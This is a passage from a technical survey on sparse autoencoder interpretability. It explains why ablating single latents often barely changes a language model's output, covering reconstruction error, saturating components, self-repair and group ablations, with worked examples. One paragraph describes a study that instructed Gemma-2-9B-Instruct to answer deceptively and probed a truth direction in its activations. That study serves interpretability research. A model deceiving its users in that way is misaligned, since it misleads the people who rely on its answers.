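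$$a^2 - \left[\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\right] = \left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 2$, giving a latent to a direction present at strength 10 lowers the training loss by 81, while doing so for one at strength 1.5 lowers it by 0.25, even if the stronger direction has no effect on the logits and the weaker one has a large effect. A direction at strength 1 or below gets no latent, so it stays in the reconstruction error $e$ no matter how much the model relies on it.

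These savings add up over every token where the direction is present, which favours frequent directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions were far more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three types only 7–9%, and nearly all of these were the most common ones. The artificial activations feed into no later layers, so the experiment can't test whether a model uses the directions an SAE learns, but it shows how strongly frequency affects which ones it learns.

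### Three reasons why a direction can be flat

The model may have used the information at an earlier layer. Layers add to the residual stream, so a vector stays there after the model uses it unless a later layer cancels it. In the spelling task, for example, attention had already copied the first letter to the final token. The latent at the original word still describes something the model computes with, and ablating the same direction a few layers earlier should change the output.

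The model may also use the information only in rare contexts, because $J$ differs from token to token. Suppose a latent fires throughout a quotation, but the model needs it only where the closing quotation mark could come. Averaging over the whole quotation would hide the latent's effect, as in the earlier example of French text. Most of the subject–verb agreement latents in Pythia-70M behaved like this, scoring high on agreement prompts but not on general text.

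Researchers can search for such contexts without ablating anything. They draw a next token from the model's predicted distribution and compute the gradient $g$ of its log-probability with respect to the activation. The average of $(g \cdot d_i)^2$ over such draws equals $s_i$. Each draw takes one backward pass and gives an estimate for every latent. Researchers could then run exact ablations at the tokens where a latent's estimate is highest.

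Finally, the model may never use the information the latent represents. A network can carry details of its input forward as a by-product of other computations, and the SAE can learn latents for them if they vary enough. A single ablation gives the same near-zero result in all three cases.

### SAEs trained on the model's output

If standard SAEs use latents for flat directions, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output should need fewer latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to minimize the KL divergence from the original output plus a penalty on the latent activations. Under this loss, a latent for a flat direction adds to the penalty without reducing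 the KL divergence.

A purely end-to-end SAE might reach the right output through computations that the original model does not perform, so Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also had to reproduce the activations at later layers. All their SAEs started with 46,080 latents. The table compares SAEs that raise the model's loss by similar amounts. A live latent is one that fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

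| Layer | Training | Latents firing per token | Live latents | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
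| 10 | Standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end, later layers matched | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The standard SAEs need at least about twice as many firing latents per token for similar performance. Enlarging the standard dictionary or training it for longer did not noticeably improve the results.

The number of live latents is a less reliable comparison. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces this number for every type of SAE with little drop in performance. The purely end-to-end SAEs also learned quite different latents from different random seeds, so many different sets of latents can produce nearly the same output. The size of one set is therefore a poor estimate of how many things the model uses. At layers 6 and 10, every SAE in the table raises the loss by more than 0.1 nats, so each omits information that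 the model uses.

To see what the extra latents represent, Braun and colleagues mapped the decoder directions at layer 6, placing similar directions close together. One region held 91 standard latents and 18 from the version that matches later layers. Many of these respond to tokens late in a text. In another region, standard latents distinguish "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the other SAE's latents fire on "by" or "from" in many contexts. But in a region for the marker that separates documents, the standard SAE had 2 latents and the other had 48.

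The clearest flat direction was at layer 10. One region of the map held 593 standard latents and only 2 from the SAE trained to match later layers. The latents in this region had no common theme, but all pointed away from the direction with the most variance in the activations, which is almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token of a text. Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction, at every token except the first, with the component from another text. The KL divergence was 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. The standard SAE reconstructs this component accurately throughout the text, while the SAE trained to match later layers reconstructs it almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly afterwards (0.262).

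This test is stronger than a single-latent ablation because it replaces everything along the direction, including what other latents and the reconstruction error contribute. But it doesn't show that the 593 latents are inert. Only a component of each latent lies along this direction, and the rest may matter, as Delisle and Tan found for the most damaging latents in four of their models. The test also resembles mean-ablation in replacing the component with one from another text, so the output could still depend on the component's typical value.

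### Latents that write coherent words

One can also use a latent's weights to predict whether the output should respond to it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) pass each decoder direction through the model's final normalization and output matrix. This gives every vocabulary token a score, and the scores estimate which tokens the latent promotes.

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if it passes three tests. Its ten highest-scoring tokens must be spelled alike, the model's embeddings of those tokens must point in similar directions, and the scores must be concentrated, as measured by the entropy of the top 100. They set each threshold at the median for one layer two thirds of the way through the model and apply it at every layer. One latent that passes in Gemma-2-9B has "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top tokens. On average, about 26% of latents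 per layer pass in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu and Deng then ablated 100 semantic latents at each of eight layers in each model, from layer 5 to 40 in Gemma and from 16 to 30 in Llama. For each latent, they used the text that activates it most strongly, cut off at the token where the activation peaks. As a control, they ablated a latent that fails all three tests, has a decoder vector within 5% of the same length, and fires at the same token. They found a control for 51 to 99 of the 100 latents at each layer. Across the 16 layers, the median KL ranged from 0.02 to 0.38 for the semantic latents and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for the controls.

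| Model | Layer | Median KL, semantic latents | Median KL, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 0.0156 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.0230 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.1012 | 0.0003 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 0.3782 | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.0677 | 0.0035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.1833 | 0.0034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.1918 | 0.0048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 0.2206 | 0.0019 |

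These controls are near-null latents. The result fits the view that the later layers ignore their directions, but the controls may also have smaller effects because they activate more weakly. Liu and Deng matched the decoder vectors, which many SAEs give the same length anyway, but not the activations. The semantic latent is at its peak on its own best text, while the control merely happens to fire there, perhaps weakly. Even if the output were equally sensitive to both directions, activations 4 to 28 times as large would produce the gaps in the table, which are factors of roughly 20 to 760, because KL grows with the square of the activation.

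Liu and Deng also look for latents that affect attention in the next layer, and they don't conclude that the remaining latents are idle. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others to set how much attention each one gets. Liu and Deng estimate from the weights alone how a latent would distribute a head's attention if it supplied the query and every latent in the dictionary were available as a key. They call a latent a query specialist if at least one head gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

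Ablating query specialists changed the predicted head's attention at that token by a median KL of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer, compared with 0.00004 to 0.0017 for matched controls. This KL compares attention weights, so the experiment does not show how much the next-token probabilities changed. It also shares the problem with unmatched activations. Still, a latent whose top tokens look like nonsense may help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to.

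### Random networks and random directions

A latent's strongest activations can follow a clear pattern even in a network that has learned nothing, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Such patterns are often why people suspect that a near-null latent matters.

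For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activate it. The same language model then saw texts with some tokens highlighted and used the explanation to judge whether the highlighting was right. Scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in larger models. They fell close to chance in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

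The explanation is probably that language already has structure, such as recurring words, and a random network passes much of it on. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas latents from trained networks became less token-specific in later layers. A latent that fires on one token can therefore appear without much learned computation. Many of the single-token latents reported by Cho and colleagues may be of this kind.

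The result removes an argument for expecting ablation to have a large effect, because a high interpretability score may reflect the input alone. It doesn't show that latents in trained networks are unused, and Heap and colleagues say that they do not claim this. Nor is it direct evidence about ablation. A random network predicts text very badly, but its output does respond to its activations, so ablating one of its latents could change the output a good deal.

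Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the model trained, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 latents. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values, another fixes the encoder, and a third lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. Fully trained SAEs explained more variance (0.85 against 0.79 for the baselines) and scored slightly higher on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and on a test of how well single latents pick out a concept (0.72 against 0.69). On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

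The editing result bears most directly on use, because editing changes the model's activations. If nearly random directions work as well as learned ones, a good editing score is little evidence that the model computes with the learned directions. But training can still shape the directions considerably in the baseline with a similarity limit. A decoder direction of length 1 can consist of 0.8 units of its random start and 0.6 units of any perpendicular direction that training favours, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that direction.

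These benchmarks also score whole dictionaries, and an average can hide differences between single latents. Noël compares single latents with random directions, which is more relevant here. After correction for the length of the removed vector, the results suggest that removing a trained latent changes the output somewhat more than removing a random direction, at least in that small sample.

### A contrast between two single-cell models

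Ablation effects are sometimes specific in one model and absent in another. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene activity measurements from millions of cells, with genes in place of words. Many latents fire on genes that belong to a known biological process, so one can test whether ablating a latent changes the model's output for those genes more than for others.

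Kendiukhov ablated 50 latents with rich biological annotations at layer 11 of Geneformer and divided the logit change at the annotated genes by the change elsewhere. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 latents had a ratio above 2. At layer 7 of scGPT, the median was 0.98, and none of the 50 latents had a ratio above 2.

The scGPT figure is weak evidence that the latents record biology the model does not use. Kendiukhov suggests a simpler cause. scGPT takes each gene's activity level as input, but the stored data no longer contained the original levels, so the experiment set every gene to 1.0. The SAE had learned from activations computed with real levels, but the ablations ran on inputs that scGPT would never normally receive. The ratio also measures only specificity, so it is near 1 when an ablation changes all genes' outputs equally, whether by a lot or hardly at all.

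### Dense latents and the unembedding's blind spot

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens once looked like good candidates for training artefacts, because they are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them and an SAE is supposed to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B.

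After the subspace spanned by the dense latents was removed from the activations at layer 25, a new SAE trained on what remained learned very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream, although this alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

There is evidence that the model uses some latents in a small group aligned with directions that the unembedding, the model's output matrix, almost ignores. This group makes up only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 but 40% of the dense ones. Ablating some of them changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, far more than ablating 50 randomly chosen latents did. One would expect these latents to be flat, because layer 25 is the last layer and only the final normalization and the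 unembedding come after it.

This happens because the final normalization rescales the vector according to its length before the unembedding. Suppose the part that directly affects the logits has length 3, and a perpendicular part with no direct effect on them has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the perpendicular part reduces the length to 3. Normalization then leaves the remaining part 5/3 times as large as before, and every logit grows by the same factor. In the earlier example with "is" at 0.7 and "are" at 0.3, the probability of "is" rises to 0.80, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.49 nats, and the KL is 0.031.

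Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism by ablating a pair of these latents while holding the normalization factor at its original value, which made the change in entropy much smaller. A direction can therefore have an effect in the full computation even if multiplying it by the unembedding suggests that it has none. Estimates like those of Liu and Deng, which consider one decoder direction by itself, can't detect this effect.

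Other latents in the same group had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some carry a signal for attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content. If so, these latents would record information that remains after earlier layers have used it.

The evidence that dense latents have a function is stronger for some than for others. Sun and colleagues classify some as position latents because the activation along their direction correlates with the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the text. This correlation shows what the direction tracks, but later layers might not use it. The entropy results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions, but those interventions remove all variation along a direction, which is a larger change than ablating one latent.

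### How much a null result can rule out

One context where a latent matters is enough to show that the model uses it. Showing that the model doesn't use it is harder, because a limited sample can only put an upper bound on how often the latent matters. If researchers ablate it at $n$ independent tokens where it fires and see no effect at any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tokens with an effect is about $3/n$. With 300 tokens, the bound is 1%. With five, the minimum that Cho and colleagues required, the exact bound is 45%.

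The bound also applies only to the kind of text in the sample. Delisle and Tan measured ablation effects on Wikipedia, and many SAE experiments use general web text. If the model relies on a latent mainly when it writes code, more Wikipedia text would lower the bound without helping researchers find the effect.

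## The view that the reconstruction error keeps what was removed

Ablating a latent can also have little effect on the output because the SAE captured only part of the concept the latent represents. The ablation leaves the rest in the reconstruction error $e$, where later layers can still use it, so the model may rely on the concept even though the latent looks near-null.

### How much the error has to hold

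Suppose an activation contains 10 units of a concept, measured along a direction of length 1. The SAE has a latent with that direction, but its activation is only 8, so the reconstruction error contains the other 2 units. Ablating the latent reduces the concept from 10 units to 2.

If the later layers respond linearly, ablating the latent changes the logits by 80% as much as removing the whole concept would. In the earlier example, where "is" has a probability of 0.7, suppose the whole concept raises the logit of "is" by 1.0. Ablating the latent then lowers the logit by 0.8 and gives a KL of 0.073, compared with 0.116 for full removal. The measured KL is about a third too small, but still large.

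If the response is linear, ablation therefore has almost no effect only when the error holds most of the concept. Ablating a latent that holds a tenth of the concept gives about a hundredth of the KL from removing all of it. The error alone could explain the 33- to 464-fold gap between the median and the largest KL in Noël's samples only if the typical latent held just 5–17% of its concept while the strongest latent held all of its own.

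SAEs reconstruct activations too well for the reconstruction error to explain small ablation effects in general. If the error holds a share $s$ of every concept and the concepts' directions are perpendicular, the error contains $s^2$ of the variance. The released Gemma Scope SAE that Noël measured left 13.7% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to $s \approx 0.37$. At that value, ablating a latent would still produce 63% of the full logit change and about 40% of the full KL.

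An SAE can capture some concepts much worse than it does on average. If the error holds 90% of a concept, it holds 81% of that concept's variance, so such concepts could make up at most 17% of the variance in this SAE. There could still be many of them, because a concept of size 1 has only a hundredth of the variance of one of size 10.

Weak concepts are also the ones a ReLU SAE captures worst. With the penalty of $\lambda = 2$ from the previous section's example, the SAE captures 9 of 10 units of a strong concept but only 0.2 of 1.2 units of a weak one, so five sixths of the weak concept stays in the error. The effect of ablating the weak concept's latent would therefore be much smaller than the effect of removing the whole concept, though that full effect may also be small.

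### Leftovers along the decoder direction and beside it

Newer SAEs underestimate activations less. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that Gemma Scope reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the original activations. A reconstruction can be 10% too short even if every firing latent has the right activation. This happens if the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and holds 19% of the original activation's squared length.

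If $d_i$ has length 1, changing a firing latent's activation from $a_i$ to $a_i + e \cdot d_i$ lowers the squared error by $(e \cdot d_i)^2$. In the example, raising the activation from 8 to 10 would lower it by 4. The error is therefore perpendicular to the decoder direction of every firing latent when their activations give the best possible reconstruction, and any leftover along $d_i$ comes from a poor activation.

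Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the encoder, using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They kept the decoder directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects latents one by one for each token and fits their activations. With the same number of firing latents, this lowered the unexplained variance by only 3–5%. Most of the error in these SAEs therefore probably doesn't lie along the directions of the latents that fire.

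But the latent's direction $d_i$ may differ from the concept's direction. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.8. The best activation for 10 units of the concept is then 8, which leaves an error of length 6 perpendicular to $d_i$. Ablating the latent doesn't remove this error, which contains 3.6 units along the concept's direction. More than a third of the concept therefore remains, even though the activation was optimal.

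The error also holds the whole concept at tokens where the concept is present but the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1, and the concept has a strength of 5 at one token and 0.9 at each of the next ten. The latent fires only at the first token. Ablating the latent at every token removes 5 units and leaves 9 units spread over the other tokens, where later attention heads can still read them.

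### Later components that saturate

A small part of the concept left in the reconstruction error can hide a large effect if a later component responds nonlinearly. Suppose a neuron gives a fixed output whenever the concept exceeds 1 unit and is off otherwise. If ablating the latent reduces the concept from 10 units to 2, the neuron's output doesn't change, but removing the whole concept would switch it off.

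Attention can behave similarly, but the same leftover amount of a concept can hide most of the effect of ablation in one text and very little in another. Suppose a head's score for one token equals the size of the concept there, and every other token has a score of 0. With one other token, reducing the concept from 10 to 2 lowers the head's weight on the first token from nearly 1 to 0.88. With 100 other tokens, the same reduction lowers the weight from 0.995 to 0.07.

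The gradient is zero both in this case and when the model doesn't use the concept, so it can't distinguish the two. At 10 units, small changes in the concept don't change the saturated neuron's output. Guo and colleagues note that the effect of a full ablation also depends on how the gradient changes as the latent is ablated. For a saturated neuron, the gradient stays at zero until the concept has almost disappeared, and ablating the latent doesn't remove enough of the concept to reach that point.

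### Later layers that make up for the ablation

The leftover in $e$ is present before any later layer runs. Later layers can also restore part of what the ablation removed, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model to keep later layers from restoring it. The number of completions that went off course fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other, while removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. The experiment didn't test removing the direction at a single layer, so it doesn't measure how much the later layers would have restored. To separate repair from leftovers, researchers can hold the outputs of later layers at their pre-ablation values, which prevents repair but leaves the content of $e$ in the residual stream.

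### What the error contains

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the reconstruction error is just noise that the model ignores. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, which changed the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction.

According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap between reconstruction errors and random perturbations disappears when the errors are compared with perturbations along the difference between two real activations instead. A plausible reason is that real activations vary mostly along directions that the model responds to, while a random direction is mostly made up of directions it doesn't respond to. So the errors seem to resemble ordinary variation in the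 activations rather than random noise, and they aren't unusually harmful.

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to its SAE error, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe also predicted the squared length of the error with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95 for most SAEs, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

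A predictable error could come from latents that consistently capture too little. If a latent always captures 80% of the activation's component along its direction, the missing 20% is a linear function of the activation. A concept with no latent also gives a linear error, because all of it is missing every time. Only consistent under-capture can make a latent look near-null.

Two of the findings suggest that missing concepts account for much of the linear part. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of around 0.5 between this part and the activation, whereas it would be close to 1 if the part came mainly from reconstructions that were uniformly too short. The linear part also shrinks as dictionaries grow, which they interpret as larger SAEs learning concepts that smaller ones lack. This interpretation depends on the nonlinear part staying constant as SAEs grow, which they observed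 in middle layers at a fixed L0. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which applies the same regressions to SAEs for specific domains, starts from the hypothesis that much of the error consists of linear features that the SAE hasn't learned.

The nonlinear part of the error is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the latents of the one for the nonlinear part scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. That SAE also left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The original SAE's reconstruction predicts about half of the variance of the nonlinear error, so this error might overlap with what the firing latents represent. But Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly true by definition, because they compute the nonlinear error by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation.

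When either part of the reconstruction error was added back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part. The error therefore contains information that the model uses, but this doesn't show that it is the same information the latents hold.

The errors of some SAEs may matter much less. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single TopK SAE on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the SAE reconstructs the activation at the layer with the largest estimated influence on the next-token prediction. With 64 latents firing per token, replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas doing the same with a standard TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. They attribute the gain to the SAE discarding parts of the activation perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction.

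If that is right, the error of this SAE holds little that the model needs. But the method chooses which layer to edit using the actual next token, which is what the model has to predict, so part of the gain may come from this choice. Removing something perpendicular to the gradient has no first-order effect on the loss, so the explanation works only if the model's response is nonlinear.

### Circuits that include the error

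Marks and colleagues measured what SAE errors contribute to subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" over "have" after "The girl that the teachers see". They represented Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B as graphs in which each latent and each SAE error, at each token position, is a node. The SAEs cover the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. They estimated each node's effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms and kept the nodes with the largest effects as a circuit.

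To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured the model's performance $m(C)$. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. Circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 nodes in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. The evaluation left out the first third of the layers, where many nodes respond to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

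Removing the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits severely reduced faithfulness, and adding more latents could not bring it back to its previous maximum. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs reduced faithfulness less. So the residual errors contain something that the task requires and the latents lack. Residual errors may matter more because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers, while an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it.

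Marks and colleagues found that removing a few of the circuit's nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on this task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. This is the strongest evidence from the task against the view that the errors keep what was removed. If the errors held enough information about the subject's number for the model to choose the right verb, the model should still have performed well. The errors therefore seem to be necessary for the task without being a backup for the latents.

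Marks and colleagues selected these latents for their large effects, so the result may not apply to latents whose ablation has almost no effect. The ablated nodes can also lie at several layers. Content that passes through in the error at one layer may activate a latent at a later layer, and ablating that latent would remove the content there. Ablating a single latent leaves any such later latent in place.

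More recent circuit methods have kept the error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network similar to an SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input. For each input, it adds an error term equal to the difference between the real and predicted outputs. It estimates an error node's direct effect on a later node by multiplying the error vector by the later node's gradient with respect to that vector. The method can then rank errors alongside latents, but it treats each error as a single node, so the ranking doesn't show which concepts the error contains.

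### Removing the whole direction

One way to test for leftovers is to remove everything along the latent's direction, including what other latents and the error contribute. If $d_i$ has length 1, the edited activation is

$$x - (x \cdot d_i)\,d_i$$

If removing the whole direction changes the output much more than subtracting $a_i d_i$ does, something else along $d_i$ was hiding the effect. The test doesn't show whether that was the error or other latents, and it misses content outside the decoder direction. In the example with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the remaining 3.6 units are in an error perpendicular to $d_i$, so the test would remove none of them.

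An activation has some component even along a random direction. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, that component is typically about 1/48 of the activation's length. When the activation is long and the latent fires weakly, removing the whole component along the latent's direction could be a much larger edit than ablating the latent. To compare the effects of these two edits, researchers therefore need to remove random directions as a control and edit only the tokens where the latent fires.

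In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. An earlier method had identified a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones. Removing this whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers. Ablating the 16 latents whose decoder directions were most aligned with it changed 6.8%, and ablating 16 random latents changed 0.7%.

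The gap between 18.1% and 6.8% could come from the error or from other latents. Some of it probably comes from other latents, because a different group of 16 latents, which also ranked highly by the model's gradient, changed 12.1% of the answers. But ablating a latent also removes content unrelated to the truth direction, so these percentages aren't shares of the direction's effect. A cleaner test would subtract only the error's component along the direction, $(e \cdot t)\,t$, where $e$ is the error and $t$ is the direction with length 1. The study also used a probe's direction, which may not match any single latent.

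Removing a whole direction sometimes changes a model's outputs little, and this can't be because part of the activation remains along that direction. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers that process sequences of brackets. Probes identified directions in the residual stream related to nesting depth and distance. Removing these directions had a negligible effect on the models' behaviour, while removing the same number of random directions had a much larger effect when that number was small.

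The model doesn't seem to use this information, but the rest of the experiment makes that less certain. Removing the probe-aligned components from the query and key vectors reduced attention to the top of the stack (the most recent bracket still open) by 0.78 to 0.89. This doesn't contradict the other result, which measures behaviour rather than attention. But a null result from removing a direction in the residual stream doesn't prove that no later computation depends on it.

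### Removing the latent and the error together

Researchers can also remove the latent alone, the error alone, and both at once, then compare the results. In the table's example, the latent holds 8 of the 10 units and the error holds the other 2. The whole concept raises the logit of "is" by 1.0.

| Removed | Concept remaining | Logit change, linear response | Logit change, response that saturates above 1 unit |
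|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Error | 8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the response is linear, ablating the latent lowers the logit by 0.8 with or without the error. If the response saturates, ablation lowers the logit by 0 with the error and by 1.0 without it. So if a latent has an effect only without the error, the error probably contains a leftover that masks the effect. If the response is linear and the error holds 9 of the 10 units, ablating the latent lowers the logit by 0.1 in both settings, so comparing them does not reveal the leftover. The only sign of it would be a large effect from removing the error, which anything else in the error could also cause.

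In a real model, removing the whole reconstruction error can change how the later layers respond to every latent. A near-null latent may gain an effect just as the others do, so the measurement needs matched controls. Removing only the error's component along $d_i$, which is easy to compute for each token, would be less disruptive because the rest of the error stays in place.

Most experiments use only one of the two settings. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edits the latents of models that control robots, and *PhysSAE* (2026) studies neural networks for physics problems. Both keep the error. Keeping it works for measuring what a latent contributes to the original model, but it can't show whether the error contains part of the concept.

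Delisle and Tan, by contrast, ablated every live latent inside the reconstruction, so a leftover in the error couldn't have hidden any effects. Their results therefore indirectly test this explanation across whole dictionaries. In most of their models, though not in the Gemma ones, the effects were still highly skewed, so some other cause must produce most of the skew there, at least in these small dictionaries.

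There doesn't appear to be a published experiment that ablates every latent in a dictionary both with and without the error, or that removes the whole component along every decoder direction. The first would take about twice as much compute as an ordinary ablation of every latent, because all latents at a given token share the same unablated runs and each needs only one additional run. Delisle and Tan have already run the ablations without the error for their dictionaries, so repeating them with the error in place would complete the comparison.

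## Whether removing groups of latents restores the effect

Removing several latents at once is the first experiment that can distinguish between the explanations. If several latents share an effect, zeroing all of them should change the output about as much as removing the whole concept. If later layers don't use what the latents represent, zeroing the group should have as little effect as zeroing each latent alone. If the reconstruction error holds part of the concept, the effect should grow as researchers zero more latents, then level off and increase further only when they remove the error too.

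The table shows these predictions for two concepts, one that raises the logit of "is" by 1.0 and one that later layers ignore. The values are changes in that logit, assuming a linear response.

| What holds the concept | One latent ablated | All five ablated | All five and the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five latents, equally | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Five latents hold half, the error the other half | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
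| Five latents, but later layers ignore the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the response saturates, the part of the signal left in the reconstruction error may be enough to keep a later neuron on. Ablating all five latents in the second row would then have no effect, and only the last column would distinguish that row from the third. The measurement view implies nothing specific about groups, because a group ablated at the wrong token looks as inert as a single latent. The test therefore has to include tokens where the latents fire.

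### Comparing the joint effect with the sum

A joint effect means little without the single effects of the same latents. A group of 200 latents may change the output a good deal only because 200 tiny effects add up, or because one of the 200 is strong. The useful quantity is super-additivity, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single ones. For two components A and B with effects $d_A$ and $d_B$ and joint effect $d_{AB}$, *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) defines it as

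$$E_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

In DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, ablating two rows of a feed-forward layer together raised the loss by 2.04, while the two single-row effects add up to only about 0.03. The excess, $E_{AB}$, was 2.01. Suppressing both rows by half gave an excess of only 0.05, so most of the damage appears when both rows are nearly gone. The rows are model weights rather than SAE latents, but the result shows that two components can have almost no effect when ablated one at a time and still be essential as a pair.

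The readout affects how to interpret super-additivity. Let $\delta^{(i)}$ be the logit changes from ablating latent $i$ alone. If the later layers respond linearly, the joint ablation changes the logits by the sum of these vectors. The quadratic rule then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{joint}} \approx \sum_i \mathrm{KL}_i + \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}_p\!\left(\delta^{(i)}, \delta^{(j)}\right)$$

where the covariance weights each token by its original probability. Latents that push the same logits in the same direction have positive covariances, so their joint KL exceeds the sum even though no later layer compensates for anything. Latents that affect unrelated logits have covariances near zero, and their KL values simply add up.

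The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, which puts a limit on this effect:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{joint}} \lesssim \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_i}\Big)^2$$

In the earlier example of five latents that fire together, the KL values from ablating each latent alone add up to 0.022. The limit is about 0.11, close to the KL of 0.116 from ablating all five together. A joint KL far above the limit would mean that the later layers respond nonlinearly, for example because one latent is enough to keep a neuron on.

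The loss is also nonlinear in the logits. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and each of two latents adds 2 to its logit. Ablating either one raises the loss by 0.062 nats, but ablating both raises it by 0.429, about 3.5 times the sum of the separate effects. The disproportion is even greater for accuracy. If the right answer leads by 2 logits and nine latents each contribute 0.3 logits to that lead, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, while removing all nine makes it wrong.

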